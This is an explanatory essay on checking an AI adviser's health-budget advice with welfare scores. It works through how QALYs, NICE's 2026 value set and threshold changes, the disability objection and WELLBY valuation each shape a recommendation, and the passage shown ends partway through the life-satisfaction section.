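# Checking policy and ethical advice with welfare scores: QALYs, life satisfaction and GDP

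## Value questions, and what it takes to check an answer cheaply

A welfare score is a number meant to show how well people are doing, or how much better off a decision would leave them. Governments and health services have long used these scores to compare policies. People now also ask AI systems for advice, and a welfare score looks like a convenient way to check it.

Suppose a regional health service has £5 million left in its yearly budget. It can buy a new cancer medicine, which would give about 150 people with advanced disease several more months of life, or it can open a therapy service for some 4,000 people with depression or anxiety. The managers ask an AI adviser, an AI system (usually a language model) that people or governments consult about decisions. The adviser recommends the therapy service because it will do more good for the money, and gives two pages of reasons.

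The figures are invented, but health services often face choices like this. When British ministers agreed in a trade deal to raise spending on new medicines by 25%, the health economist Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision*, objected that this would leave less money for existing services and prevention. She put the likely cost at £3 billion and cited York University research estimating that the same sum spent on prevention could yield 618,000 quality-adjusted life years, about three times as many as treatment would. That is a little under £5,000 per QALY. She turns a dispute about priorities into a comparison of numbers, and the managers would like to do the same with the adviser's answer.

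That answer depends partly on facts: how many therapy patients recover and for how long, how many months the medicine adds, and what those months are like. It also depends on how much a few more months for a dying person should count against a year free of depression for someone else. A value question is one like this, whose answer depends on what matters and how much, as well as on facts.

### Checkers and proxies

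By contrast, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof, which is written in a language the program can process. It accepts the proof only if every line follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or earlier lines. Finding the proof may have taken years, but checking it usually takes very little time or computation, and whoever runs the check doesn't need to understand how the proof was found or trust the person who found it. Someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the intended theorem.

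Lean is a checker, a procedure for finding out how good an answer is without having to produce it. Checkers also exist outside mathematics. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of running code to see whether it works and clicking on a web address to see whether it exists. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds sudoku, which is slow to solve but easy to check. It also describes answers that are harder to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and some answers take far longer to check than to propose. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. The budget advice is like the diet, because the adviser can produce it in moments but the managers would have to follow thousands of patients to learn how it turned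 out. Even then, they might not agree on what they had learned.

When something is too hard to check directly, people use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Programmers, for example, use unit tests, small automatic checks that run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Passing the tests is a proxy for working properly. For the budget advice, a welfare score would be a proxy for the good that each option does, and would be used to check the recommendation.

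The volume of AI output makes welfare scores more appealing. An MIT Sloan article on the economics paper "Some Simple Economics of AGI" describes people trying to review AI-written code line by line while the systems produce more than anyone can audit, so the code often ships anyway. Similarly, an office that receives hundreds of policy recommendations a month can't argue each one through, and will want a number to check them by.

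### No answer, or no cheap checker

The budget advice may be hard to check because there is no correct answer, or because the correct answer takes a lot of time and effort to establish. People tend to call both cases "hard to verify", which the post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter there expects AI systems to take over tasks that only need more time and effort to verify much sooner than the rest.

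A small example shows how there could be no single right answer. Suppose ten patients have their welfare rated out of 10. One has advanced cancer and scores 2, and the other nine have depression and score 5. A planner can fund either a medicine that would raise the cancer patient to 4 or a therapy that would raise each of the others to 6. A utilitarian planner, who adds up everyone's welfare, funds the therapy because it adds 9 points in total and the medicine adds 2. A planner who follows the philosopher John Rawls and gives priority to the worst-off person funds the medicine, because the therapy leaves that person at 2. The two planners agree on every fact but have different goals. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, study a wider family of planners, who rank policies by the welfare of the person at some chosen position in the distribution,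 such as a tenth of the way up from the bottom. Their general point is that what is "best" depends on the planner's goals.

If nothing beyond the planners' goals could settle the budget question, there is no correct answer for a welfare score to match. The score can still show whether the adviser's recommendation fits values that somebody has adopted. The dispute is then about who adopted those values and with what authority. If a second score ranked the options in the opposite order, that would not be evidence that either score was faulty.

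Research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided, usually assumes that our true preferences are encoded by a function *f* from inputs to outputs, which is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. Here the input would be the whole budget problem with all its facts, and the output would be the choice people would make if they could follow their own preferences through to the end. Researchers generally also assume that *f* lies somewhere in the polynomial hierarchy, a ranked series of problem classes whose lower levels include problems with short, quickly checkable evidence for an answer. This assumption allows a limited judge to certify an answer, for instance by hearing two AI systems debate it. The theorems depend on these assumptions and are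 not evidence that a choice between a cancer medicine and a therapy service satisfies them.

A planner who has settled on a set of values may still be unable to find the answer. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) separates what counts as welfare, which depends on values, from what we know about a policy's consequences, which depends on the state of science. Some gaps in that knowledge remain however much data we collect. Suppose the therapy service treats 4,000 people, 1,500 report that they have recovered, and 1,000 drop out and never report back. The true number of recoveries is anywhere between 1,500 and 2,500, and treating twice as many people with the same drop-out rate would leave the range of possible recovery rates just as wide. Economists call this partial identification. Manski complains that policy analysts routinely hide such ranges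 behind exact predictions, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". Reporting welfare as a single figure encourages this habit.

If a correct answer exists, a welfare score is an estimate of it and can be wrong. An auditor can test the score by spending the time and money to evaluate a handful of past decisions thoroughly, then counting how often the score picked the same option. If the score and careful human judgment disagree, that is a sign that at least one of them is wrong.

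A single question can also mix the two conditions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the uncertainty about a task's right output into a part that missing context would remove and a part that would remain whatever context was added. A task with only the removable part counts as "ideally verifiable". The missing context then works as a certificate, because a verifier that has it can test whether a proposed answer is the one that the input and the context together determine. For the budget question, the missing context might be the health service's own priorities, such as how much extra weight it gives to patients near death. Once the managers write those down, part of what looked like a question with no answer has an answer that is hard to work out. How large a part is unclear, and according to the paper, even a fully determined answer may be intractable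 to compute.

### Three tests for a score

On either reading, a score has to do three things to be of use as a checker, and each gives a test.

- **Cost:** is the score cheap to obtain?
- **Tracking:** does it track what matters across ordinary cases?
- **Pressure:** does it still track what matters when someone is trying to raise it?

Lean does well on all of them. It runs quickly, it accepts only what follows from the rules, and anyone trying to get a false theorem accepted has to find a flaw in the checker itself. Unit tests are also quick to run, and they track correctness fairly well for code written in good faith. They can fail badly under pressure, because a programmer who cares only about passing can write code that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs and is useless for everything else. This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law.

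*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that people can make an answer quick to check by doing the slow work beforehand, as an examiner does in preparing an answer key. Welfare scores work this way. Researchers first survey large numbers of people about their health or their lives. An analyst can then score another recommendation in an afternoon, as long as the old survey still fits the new case.

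If the budget question has a correct answer, a good score agrees with it most of the time. Otherwise, a good score agrees with the considered priorities of the people whose values it is supposed to represent. An evaluator can test the score in much the same way in both cases, by comparing it with slower and more careful judgments. A mismatch suggests that the score gets the answer wrong in the first case, and that it misrepresents those people's priorities in the second.

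The same essay lists five properties that make it easy to train an AI system on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking is fast, many answers can be checked at once, the check correlates closely with quality, and it ranks answers by degree. A welfare score provides speed, volume and ranking almost automatically. Close correlation with quality is the same requirement as the tracking test. A score can't create agreement on what counts as good, and the list leaves out pressure. A welfare score can therefore look like an excellent training signal before anyone has examined tracking, agreement or pressure.

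### Three candidates

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates new medicines for the National Health Service, uses QALYs to compare a new treatment with the existing one. Since April 2026, its committees have used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained.

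Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" in a national survey since April 2011. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how civil servants can use such evidence when they compare policy options.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. Governments use it to track the economy and to judge policies by the growth they bring. Growth is now a consideration in health decisions too. The Department of Health and Social Care's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026) sets out how NICE's work should support growth.

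### Tracing a value judgment without endorsing it

All three scores have built-in value judgments, such as whose ratings count, that facts alone do not settle. People can use a score without accepting its value judgments. The American economist Paul Samuelson made the general point in 1947, writing that it was legitimate for economists "to examine the consequences of various value judgments" whether or not they shared them.

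Economists use a social welfare function to rank the options open to a society. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains that the function gives each option a score, and the option with the highest score is by definition the preferred one. Different functions express different values. If a person's welfare equals what they consume, and the function adds up everyone's welfare, the best policy is the one with the highest total consumption, however unequally people share it. If the function counts only the welfare of the worst-off person, the total hardly matters. An economist can work out which policy each function ranks first. The result is a conditional claim that someone who holds those values should choose that policy, and people who reject the values can still check the reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* likewise treats many results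 in the field as theorems that clarify ethical values without implying that anyone must accept them.

So a health economist can report that the therapy service yields more QALYs per pound while believing that dying patients deserve extra weight. The managers would be wrong to read that report as a recommendation. But the AI adviser's answer, "It will do more good for the money", combines a view of what counts as good, a calculation and an endorsement. A reader can use a score to check the calculation only after someone has stated the view.

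Samuelson left the choice of welfare function to society, but society rarely chooses one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that the phrase "general Welfare" in the United States Constitution is so vague that economists have had to conjecture a welfare function instead of drawing one openly from society. Manski and Mullahy describe the usual result as "pragmatic" functions, based on a mix of guesses about what society values, surveys of preferences and what is easy to analyse. Economists who were only supposed to trace the consequences of a value judgment have therefore often had to choose the judgment too.

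Mongin (2006), in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, doubts that studying a value judgment can be cleanly separated from making one, because some words are both factual and evaluative. An economist who writes that people with enough food, schooling and health care do not live in poverty is describing their condition and also judging it tolerable. An opponent who sets the bar higher disputes the description and the judgment together. "Wellbeing" and "quality of life" seem to be words of this kind. The objection has little effect on the arithmetic, since two analysts with opposite politics will compute the same QALY total from the same table, but it does apply when someone calls that total the "health benefit".

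Mongin also argues that people who reconstruct somebody else's values can bring in their own. A social scientist describing the outlook of a typical trade unionist has to remove inconsistencies and fill gaps, and logic alone does not determine how. Managers who ask an AI adviser to rank the medicine and the therapy "by our own priorities" are asking it to reconstruct their values in the same way. If their published priorities do not mention dying patients, the ranking will depend on the weight the adviser gives those patients.

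## Scoring advice in quality-adjusted life years

The managers in the budget example could ask their AI adviser to restate "more good for the money" as a cost per QALY. Health economists compare a treatment with existing care and divide its extra cost by its extra QALYs. They call the result the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. NICE publishes its method, so an analyst can repeat the calculation and find the step where two people disagree.

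If a new arthritis treatment raises a patient's health weight from 0.6 to 0.7 for ten years, the gain is 0.1 × 10 = 1 QALY before discounting, which adjusts for when the benefits occur. Researchers make value judgments when they arrive at the weights of 0.6 and 0.7, and analysts make more when they decide how to use the result.

### Where a health weight comes from

The patient first fills in the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five answers for each, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5). The answers, in order, form a five-digit profile ranging from 11111, full health, to 55555, the worst state the questionnaire can describe (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026). There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles.

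A value set turns the profile into a weight by starting at 1 and subtracting an amount for each problem. Suppose the arthritis patient has the profile 31332, and the value set subtracts 0.08 for moderate trouble walking, 0.10 for moderate trouble with usual activities, 0.16 for moderate pain and 0.06 for slight anxiety (these amounts are invented). The weight is 1 − 0.40 = 0.6. If the treatment eases the pain from moderate to slight, and the amount subtracted for pain falls from 0.16 to 0.06, the weight rises to 0.7.

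Researchers estimate these amounts by interviewing members of the public, using a method called time trade-off. The interviewer asks someone to compare ten years in a described state, followed by death, with a shorter life in full health, and varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If someone finds six years in full health as good as ten years in the state, the state's value for that person is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

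*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Bray, 2026) describes the study behind the newest British table. The study used 1,200 interviews, most of them by video call, with a sample that matched the adult population on age, sex, ethnicity and social class. Participants valued 102 of the 3,125 states. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the subtractions, which give weights for the other 3,023.

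Patients therefore describe their own health, and the general public decides what each described state is worth. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) confirms that the institute requires the preferences to come from a representative sample of the British public, through choices like the ones above. One argument for asking the public is that everybody pays for the health service and anybody might need any part of it. Another is that patients have a stake in how highly the service rates their own condition. However, most respondents are imagining a state they have never lived in. People with a long-term condition often rate it less harshly than outsiders do, partly because they have adapted. They may have really recovered wellbeing, or they may have stopped hoping for things they once valued, and a health service shouldn't necessarily treat lowered hopes as an improvement.

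Using patients' ratings does not always help patients. Suppose patients rate life with the arthritis at 0.75 and the public rates it at 0.6. With the patients' rating, each year of their lives counts for more, but a complete cure is worth only 0.25 QALYs a year instead of 0.4.

The top of the scale is also a choice. No state can score above 1, and the calculation assumes that a year of full health is worth the same to everyone. Manski and Mullahy make the same assumption, because an analyst needs some common yardstick to compare different people's answers. As a result, the scale can't count benefits beyond the absence of problems on five dimensions. A hearing aid affects the score only if it changes the wearer's usual activities or mood, and a therapy that helps someone already at 11111 adds nothing.

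Some respondents say that they would rather die at once than spend ten years in a given health state. The interviewer then asks how many years of full health alone would be as good as ten years of full health followed by ten years in that state. Someone who answers four gives the state a weight of (4 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.6. The lowest possible answer, zero, gives −1. A medicine that keeps a patient alive for a year at −0.2 therefore scores as a loss of 0.2 QALYs, even if the patient is glad to be alive. But leaving out the negative answers would misreport what respondents said and count every added year as a benefit, however bad that year was.

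Analysts also have to decide what an answer of −1 means. They usually treat it as censored, meaning that the person might have gone lower if the interview had allowed it. They then use a statistical method called the Tobit model to estimate what the average would have been without the floor, assuming that people's values for a state follow a bell curve. Manski and Mullahy object that the estimates are fragile when the real values don't follow that curve. They also doubt that people have well-defined preferences about such extreme states, and point out that a society may not want a few very negative answers to have much influence on its policy. NICE reports that the study's steering group and quality-control team found the modelling appropriate and well justified. Manski sat on the steering group and Mullahy on the quality-control team, and they write that the experience helped prompt their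 paper.

Their larger objection is to averaging itself. Suppose five people value a health state at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.5. The mean is 0.5 and the median, the middle value, is 0.7. If the last person had said −1, the mean would fall to 0.4 and the median would not change. A cure would then be worth 0.6 QALYs a year by the mean and 0.3 by the median.

A planner who wants to maximize total health needs the mean, which takes account of how strongly each person feels. The median gives every respondent an equal say, however extreme their answer. It is one example of a quantile, a chosen position in the distribution. Manski and Mullahy describe planners who would compare treatments by a quantile of the QALYs that people end up with. These QALYs differ from person to person because the same treatment leaves patients in different states and because people value the same state differently. A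 planner who is averse to inequality would pick a low quantile and pay less attention to gains higher in the distribution.

They also show how to find a quantile without assuming a bell curve. Someone who prefers seven years of full health to ten years in the state, but prefers the ten years to six healthy ones, values the state between 0.6 and 0.7. If 40% of respondents value it below 0.6 and 55% value it below 0.7, the median lies between 0.6 and 0.7. A range is less convenient than a single weight, but it doesn't go beyond what the interviews support. Manski and Mullahy call it indefensible to treat the mean as the only reasonable choice, and leave the choice of quantile to policymakers.

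### From health weights to a cost per QALY

A QALY total is the sum of the weights for each year lived. This assumes that a state is worth the same per year whether it lasts for a month or for forty years, although respondents valued it over ten years. It also assumes that equal steps on the scale are equally valuable, so that moving someone from 0.2 to 0.4 does as much good as moving someone else from 0.6 to 0.8. These assumptions let analysts add up very different benefits. The first fits badly when people can tolerate a state for a short time but not for decades, or when a state becomes easier to live with over time.

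Discounting then makes later years count for less. NICE's standard rate is 3.5% a year for both health and costs. If the first year of the arthritis treatment counts in full, the second counts for 1 ÷ 1.035 of a year, the third for 1 ÷ 1.035², and so on. This reduces the gain from 1 QALY to about 0.86.

The main argument for discounting health is that analysts also discount costs, since a pound the health service spends next year costs it less than a pound spent now. If they discounted costs but not QALYs, delaying a programme by a year would always improve its cost per QALY, and the best plan would be to delay it forever. An argument against discounting health is that a year of life in 2056 is as good for the person living it as a year now is for someone else. At a rate of 3.5%, a QALY gained thirty years from now counts for 0.36 of one gained today, which greatly lowers the estimated benefits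 of vaccination, prevention and treatments for children. For some treatments that can cure, NICE values future costs and benefits differently, which it says lets the health service pay prices about 10% higher on average.

Suppose the arthritis treatment costs £28,000 more than existing care, paid at the start. Before discounting, the cost per QALY is £28,000. After discounting, it is £28,000 ÷ 0.86, or about £32,500. The analyst compares this with the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most that the health service will normally pay for one additional QALY. NICE's range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, so the choice of discount rate alone could have decided whether this treatment looked cost-effective. A NICE committee then weighs other evidence before deciding. In most appraisals the manufacturer submits the economic model, and studies that manufacturers pay for tend to find better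 value for money.

Dividing by total QALYs also gives every QALY the same weight, whether it goes to a cleaner or a banker. Ten people who each gain 0.1 QALYs count for as much as one person who gains 1. Equal weighting is impartial, but it ignores how ill people were to begin with, and many people think the sickest should come first.

NICE departs from equal weight through its severity modifier. The analyst works out how many QALYs patients can expect with existing care and how many they would expect without the disease. The difference is their loss. According to NICE's *Impact of adopting the EQ-5D-5L value set*, committees multiply the treatment's QALYs by 1.2 if patients lose 12 to 18 QALYs, and by 1.7 if they lose 18 or more. The lower multiplier also applies if patients lose at least 85% of the QALYs they would expect without the disease, and the higher one if they lose at least 95%.

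An older cancer patient who would otherwise expect 10 QALYs and now expects 0.4 has lost only 9.6, but that is 96% of the total, so the 1.7 weight applies. A younger patient who would otherwise expect 20 QALYs and now expects 7 has lost 65%, which is too small a share to qualify, but the loss of 13 QALYs qualifies for the 1.2 weight. If a medicine gives the cancer patient 0.3 QALYs for an extra £15,000, it costs £50,000 per QALY. The modifier raises the 0.3 to 0.51, which lowers the cost to about £29,400 per QALY.

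In the budget example, the managers would have to decide how much extra weight dying patients deserve. The severity modifier is one public body's written answer, and a manager who accepts it can check whether an adviser applied it. The modifier may not reflect what the public wants. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation founded by the pharmaceutical industry, reports that the organisation's own research found a poor match between the modifier and people's stated priorities. The extra weight also takes money from the care of other patients. At the top of the current range, a multiplier of 1.7 lets the health service pay up to £59,500 for an ordinary QALY.

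### How a new value set changed the scores of old medicines

In 2026 NICE changed two parts of this calculation, the value set and the threshold. These changes show how much a score can change when the medicines stay the same.

The old value set was for an earlier version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, which had only three answers per dimension, and it used interviews from the early 1990s. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) replaced the old weights with the new ones in the economic models from 39 past NICE decisions and kept every other number the same. It translated between the questionnaires using a survey of 50,000 people who had filled in both. The table shows the results as summarised by NICE.

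| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, better quality of life only | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

All 17 cancer medicines gained QALYs, and all 11 medicines that improved quality of life without extending life lost them. Those 11 included treatments for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea.

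The two tables cover almost the same range, with the worst state worth −0.594 in the old one and −0.567 in the new one. Between the extremes, the new weights are generally higher and closer together, and the average over all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. The old table also subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem on at least one dimension, which was 211 of its 243 states.

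This helps treatments that extend life and hurts those that only improve its quality. Suppose the value of a year in one health state rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the value of a year in a milder state rises from 0.8 to 0.85. A medicine that gives a patient one more year in the worse state would then produce 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.5, but a medicine that moves a patient from the worse state to the milder one for a year would produce 0.2 instead of 0.3. If the arthritis treatment lost the median 37% of its QALY gain, the gain would drop from 0.86 to 0.54 and its cost per QALY would rise from about £32,500 to nearly £52,000.

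Part of the shift seems to come from people's values. According to NICE's question-and-answer page *The EQ-5D-5L*, people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health. The page says that changes to the questionnaire, the interviews and the statistical modelling also contributed, and nobody has separated these effects. Biz and colleagues found pairs of health states that the two tables rank in opposite orders, so the same change in a patient's health can count as an improvement on one table and a decline on the other. Old and new costs per QALY can therefore differ even if neither contains a mistake and the public's values have not changed.

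The study is limited because it re-ran models rather than observing new decisions, used a deliberately selected sample, and had only 11 cases in the third group. NICE accepts that the effect on that group is substantial but expects little harm to patients' access, because these treatments add so few QALYs that a modest price cut can make up the loss. This is arithmetically plausible. To get back to £32,500 per QALY, the arthritis treatment's extra cost would have to fall by 37%, from £28,000 to about £17,600. If the medicine costs £100,000 and replaces care costing £72,000, a price cut of a little over 10% would be enough. However, NICE relies on confidential prices, so outsiders cannot test its claim.

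The manufacturers are less sure. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, describes the association's own comparison of 71 appraisals. The association found the same general pattern and concluded that patients could lose access to some medicines, or have it restricted. Lamb doesn't give the sizes of the effects, and the association's members sell the medicines, but the agreement on direction is useful because the association had a larger sample. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new table.

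The switch could favour either option in the managers' choice between a cancer medicine and a therapy service. The cancer medicine mainly adds months of life, so it probably scores better than before. Therapy mainly improves quality of life, so the narrower spread of weights should lower its score. But OHE points out that anxiety and depression, along with usual activities, now count for more relative to the other dimensions, while mobility and self-care count for less. We would need to run the calculation with the patients' actual profiles to know which effect is larger.

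OHE also notes a conflict between two sets of public preferences. In time trade-off interviews, people answer questions about their own lives, and the latest answers favour living longer. But when researchers ask how a health service should spend its money on people near the end of life, many respondents put quality of life ahead of extra time. Both preferences can be sincere, but a value set uses only the answers people give about their own lives, so the managers can't take a high QALY total as proof that the public would want the cancer medicine funded first.

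NICE does not plan to reopen old recommendations just because the value set has changed, so for some years a hospital may use medicines that were recommended using different weights. Most of the published figures that an AI adviser could draw on use the old value set. Someone checking its advice should find out which value set each cost per QALY is based on before comparing the figures.

### The threshold and the trade deal

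NICE (2025) announced the current range, £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, on 1 December 2025. It already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five a year. The arthritis treatment, which cost £32,500 per QALY on the old weights, was too expensive in March 2026 and acceptable in April, although its price and effects had not changed.

The increase was part of the trade deal that Edwards criticised. According to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, British pharmaceutical exports would in return enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years. The government also took the power to set the threshold by directing NICE, which until then had applied a range that no government had changed.

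Edwards's objection that the deal leaves less money for existing services is about opportunity cost, the good that the same money would have done elsewhere. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the threshold should therefore equal the existing service's cost of producing one more QALY, which they put at about £13,000. At that cost, the £28,000 for one arthritis patient would have bought about 2.2 QALYs in the rest of the service. The treatment yields 0.86, so patients as a whole end up about 1.3 QALYs worse off.

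The same editorial cites an estimate that if higher medicine prices cost the service an extra £1 billion a year, there would be around 4,500 additional deaths and nearly 120,000 lost QALYs annually. That is roughly £8,300 per QALY, well below £13,000, so the two figures must rest on different estimates of what the service achieves with its money. Such differences grow in longer forecasts. BMJ Group publicised an analysis that predicted 229,000 additional deaths by 2036 unless the government provides more funding. A critique, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that this figure is at least as uncertain as the contested estimate of opportunity cost it relies on. The dispute is mostly about the size of the loss. If the budget is fixed, it is harder to dispute that there would be a loss, because the new range starts at nearly twice £13,000.

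Raising the threshold can also raise prices. A company that would have sold a medicine at £28,000 per QALY can now ask for more, and Vallejo-Torres and colleagues complain that the government did not assess this effect. Since NICE was already recommending nine out of ten medicines, much of the extra money could go on medicines that patients would have received anyway.

*Changes to NICE regulations* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) reports the government's response to its consultation on ministers' new power to direct NICE. Of the 203 responses, 76% opposed a plan to free NICE from its duty to consult the public on changes that follow from a minister's direction. Many respondents feared political interference, while several wanted ministers to go further and direct NICE on matters such as the discount rate. The government went ahead, arguing that the threshold determines how much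 of the health budget goes to new treatments, which is a matter of public policy for elected ministers, and that NICE would keep control of its other methods. It also said that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a threshold that ministers had already set, though it could consult on how to apply it.

This reply concerns who should choose the threshold and does not address the £13,000 estimate. Ministers can reasonably claim the authority to spend more on medicines than the health gains alone would justify, for instance because they expect exports and investment in return. Parliament and the public then need to know how much health they are giving up. UA.News' *UK audit office to examine US drug deal*, citing Politico Europe, says that the government does not plan to publish its modelling of costs and benefits, and that the National Audit Office has begun preliminary inquiries. OHE supports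 a role for ministers but still asks whether any evidence lay behind the new numbers.

*15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports the manufacturers' association's estimate of how many patients would gain. Those patients are easy to identify because they have a diagnosis and there is a named medicine for it. People who wait longer for a scan or a hip operation as a result will never know that the threshold contributed to the delay.

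Someone scoring an adviser's answer can deal with this by separating two uses of the threshold. NICE's current range helps to predict whether NICE would recommend a treatment. An estimate of opportunity cost helps to judge whether buying it would leave patients healthier overall. Since that estimate is uncertain, it is safer to work out the answer at several values. The arthritis treatment loses health overall at both £13,000 and £25,000 per QALY, since £28,000 would buy 1.1 QALYs elsewhere even at the higher figure, so the exact estimate doesn't matter much here.

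### The disability objection

The most serious moral objection to QALYs concerns saving lives. Suppose two people aged 40 will both die without the same treatment and live another twenty years with it. One is otherwise in full health. The other uses a wheelchair after a spinal injury and has a health weight of 0.6. Without discounting, saving the first produces 20 QALYs and saving the second produces 12. If the treatment costs £500,000, that is £25,000 per QALY for the first person and almost £42,000 for the second. At a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, the calculation supports saving only the first. Saving five people in the second person's situation also counts the same as saving three in the first person's.

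The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, because a disabled person's first misfortune becomes a reason to inflict a second. Harris held that when a life is at stake, what should count is the person's wish to go on living, and the person in the wheelchair may want that as much as anyone else.

Defenders of the QALY reply that agencies like NICE appraise treatments for whole groups and don't choose between individual patients. A patient with a spinal injury gets a recommended heart operation on the same terms as anyone else. This answers the objection in ordinary cases, but not when the disability is part of the illness being treated, as with a medicine that prolongs life for people with muscular dystrophy. The low weight then applies to the whole group, so each year of life gained counts for less than a year gained by other patients.

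Peter Singer and colleagues gave a different defence in 1995. They argued that self-interested people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that produces the most QALYs, because it gives each of them the best prospects. People who think one person's gain cannot make up for another person's death will reject this reasoning, and calculating QALYs can't settle the disagreement.

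The strongest practical reply is that raising the weight would make treatments for the disability score worse. If analysts gave the person in the wheelchair a weight of 1, both lives would count equally, but a therapy to restore movement, or a better treatment for the pain that often follows a spinal injury, would gain no QALYs because the patient would already be at the top of the scale. At 0.6, a complete cure gains 0.4 QALYs a year. The low weight therefore counts against disabled people when they need rescue but in their favour when they need treatment for the disability.

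The 2026 national value set raised most weights, so in general, prolonging the life of someone in poor health now counts for more and improving that person's health counts for less. NICE acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because their treatments may look less cost-effective. It promises to make more use of the flexibility its committees already have.

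Another way to answer the objection is to weight added years separately. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, publishes a measure called equal value of life years gained alongside the usual QALY. It gives every year of life that a treatment adds the same weight, 0.851, which is roughly the average for healthy Americans. Improvements in years that the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in a QALY. The two 40-year-olds each receive 20 × 0.851, or about 17 units, which removes the objection, and relieving pain for the patient in the wheelchair still adds to the score.

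The equal-value measure leaves out information about what the added years are like. Suppose two cancer medicines both add two years of life, one at a quality weight of 0.9 and the other, because of its side effects, at 0.5. They produce 1.8 and 1.0 QALYs, but about 1.7 units each on the equal-value measure. Most patients would care about the difference in quality of life. Reporting both figures shows whether a recommendation depends on how the analyst valued the added years.

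American law has taken the objection further than British practice. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration its public health insurance by a ranked list of treatments because it might discriminate against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, to use a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. It also forbids a federally funded research institute to set such a threshold for what counts as cost-effective care. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but not using evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services forbids organisations that receive its money, including state insurance programmes, to deny or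 limit care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

These laws restrict how public bodies use QALY figures, but researchers can still calculate them. If an AI adviser recommended a treatment to an American state programme because the treatment's cost per QALY was below the dollar equivalent of £35,000, the recommendation could be unlawful even if the calculations were correct.

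## Scoring advice in life satisfaction

Life satisfaction scores come from people rating the life they are living, whereas the weights in a QALY come from members of the public, most of whom are imagining a health problem they don't have. If an AI adviser claims that a therapy service will do more good than a cancer medicine, an analyst can ask how much therapy improves the way patients rate their own lives.

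The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and people answer from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". It surveys more than 300,000 people aged 16 and over each year. The national average leaves out children, as well as adults in care homes and prisons, who are probably among the least satisfied. The ONS also asks how worthwhile people find what they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. Analysts mostly use the life satisfaction question, partly because so many surveys include it and partly because the answer reflects both people's feelings and their judgment of how life compares with their goals.

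### From survey answers to pounds

The unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. An analyst estimates how much a programme changes life satisfaction, then multiplies the change by the number of people and the number of years. To compare the result with costs, the analyst converts WELLBYs into money.

Suppose a befriending scheme for lonely people raises the life satisfaction of 500 people by 0.3 points each for two years. The scheme produces 0.3 × 500 × 2 = 300 WELLBYs. HM Treasury recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The benefit is therefore £3.9 million, with a range of £3 million to £4.8 million.

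The 0.3 is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. People who join a befriending scheme may be more outgoing than those who don't, or may already be getting over a bad year, so the scheme may not have caused all of the difference between the two groups. The Treasury has most confidence in randomised trials and in natural experiments, such as lottery wins, where chance decides who is affected. It accepts a simple comparison of members and non-members only when theory and evidence from other places and times support the result.

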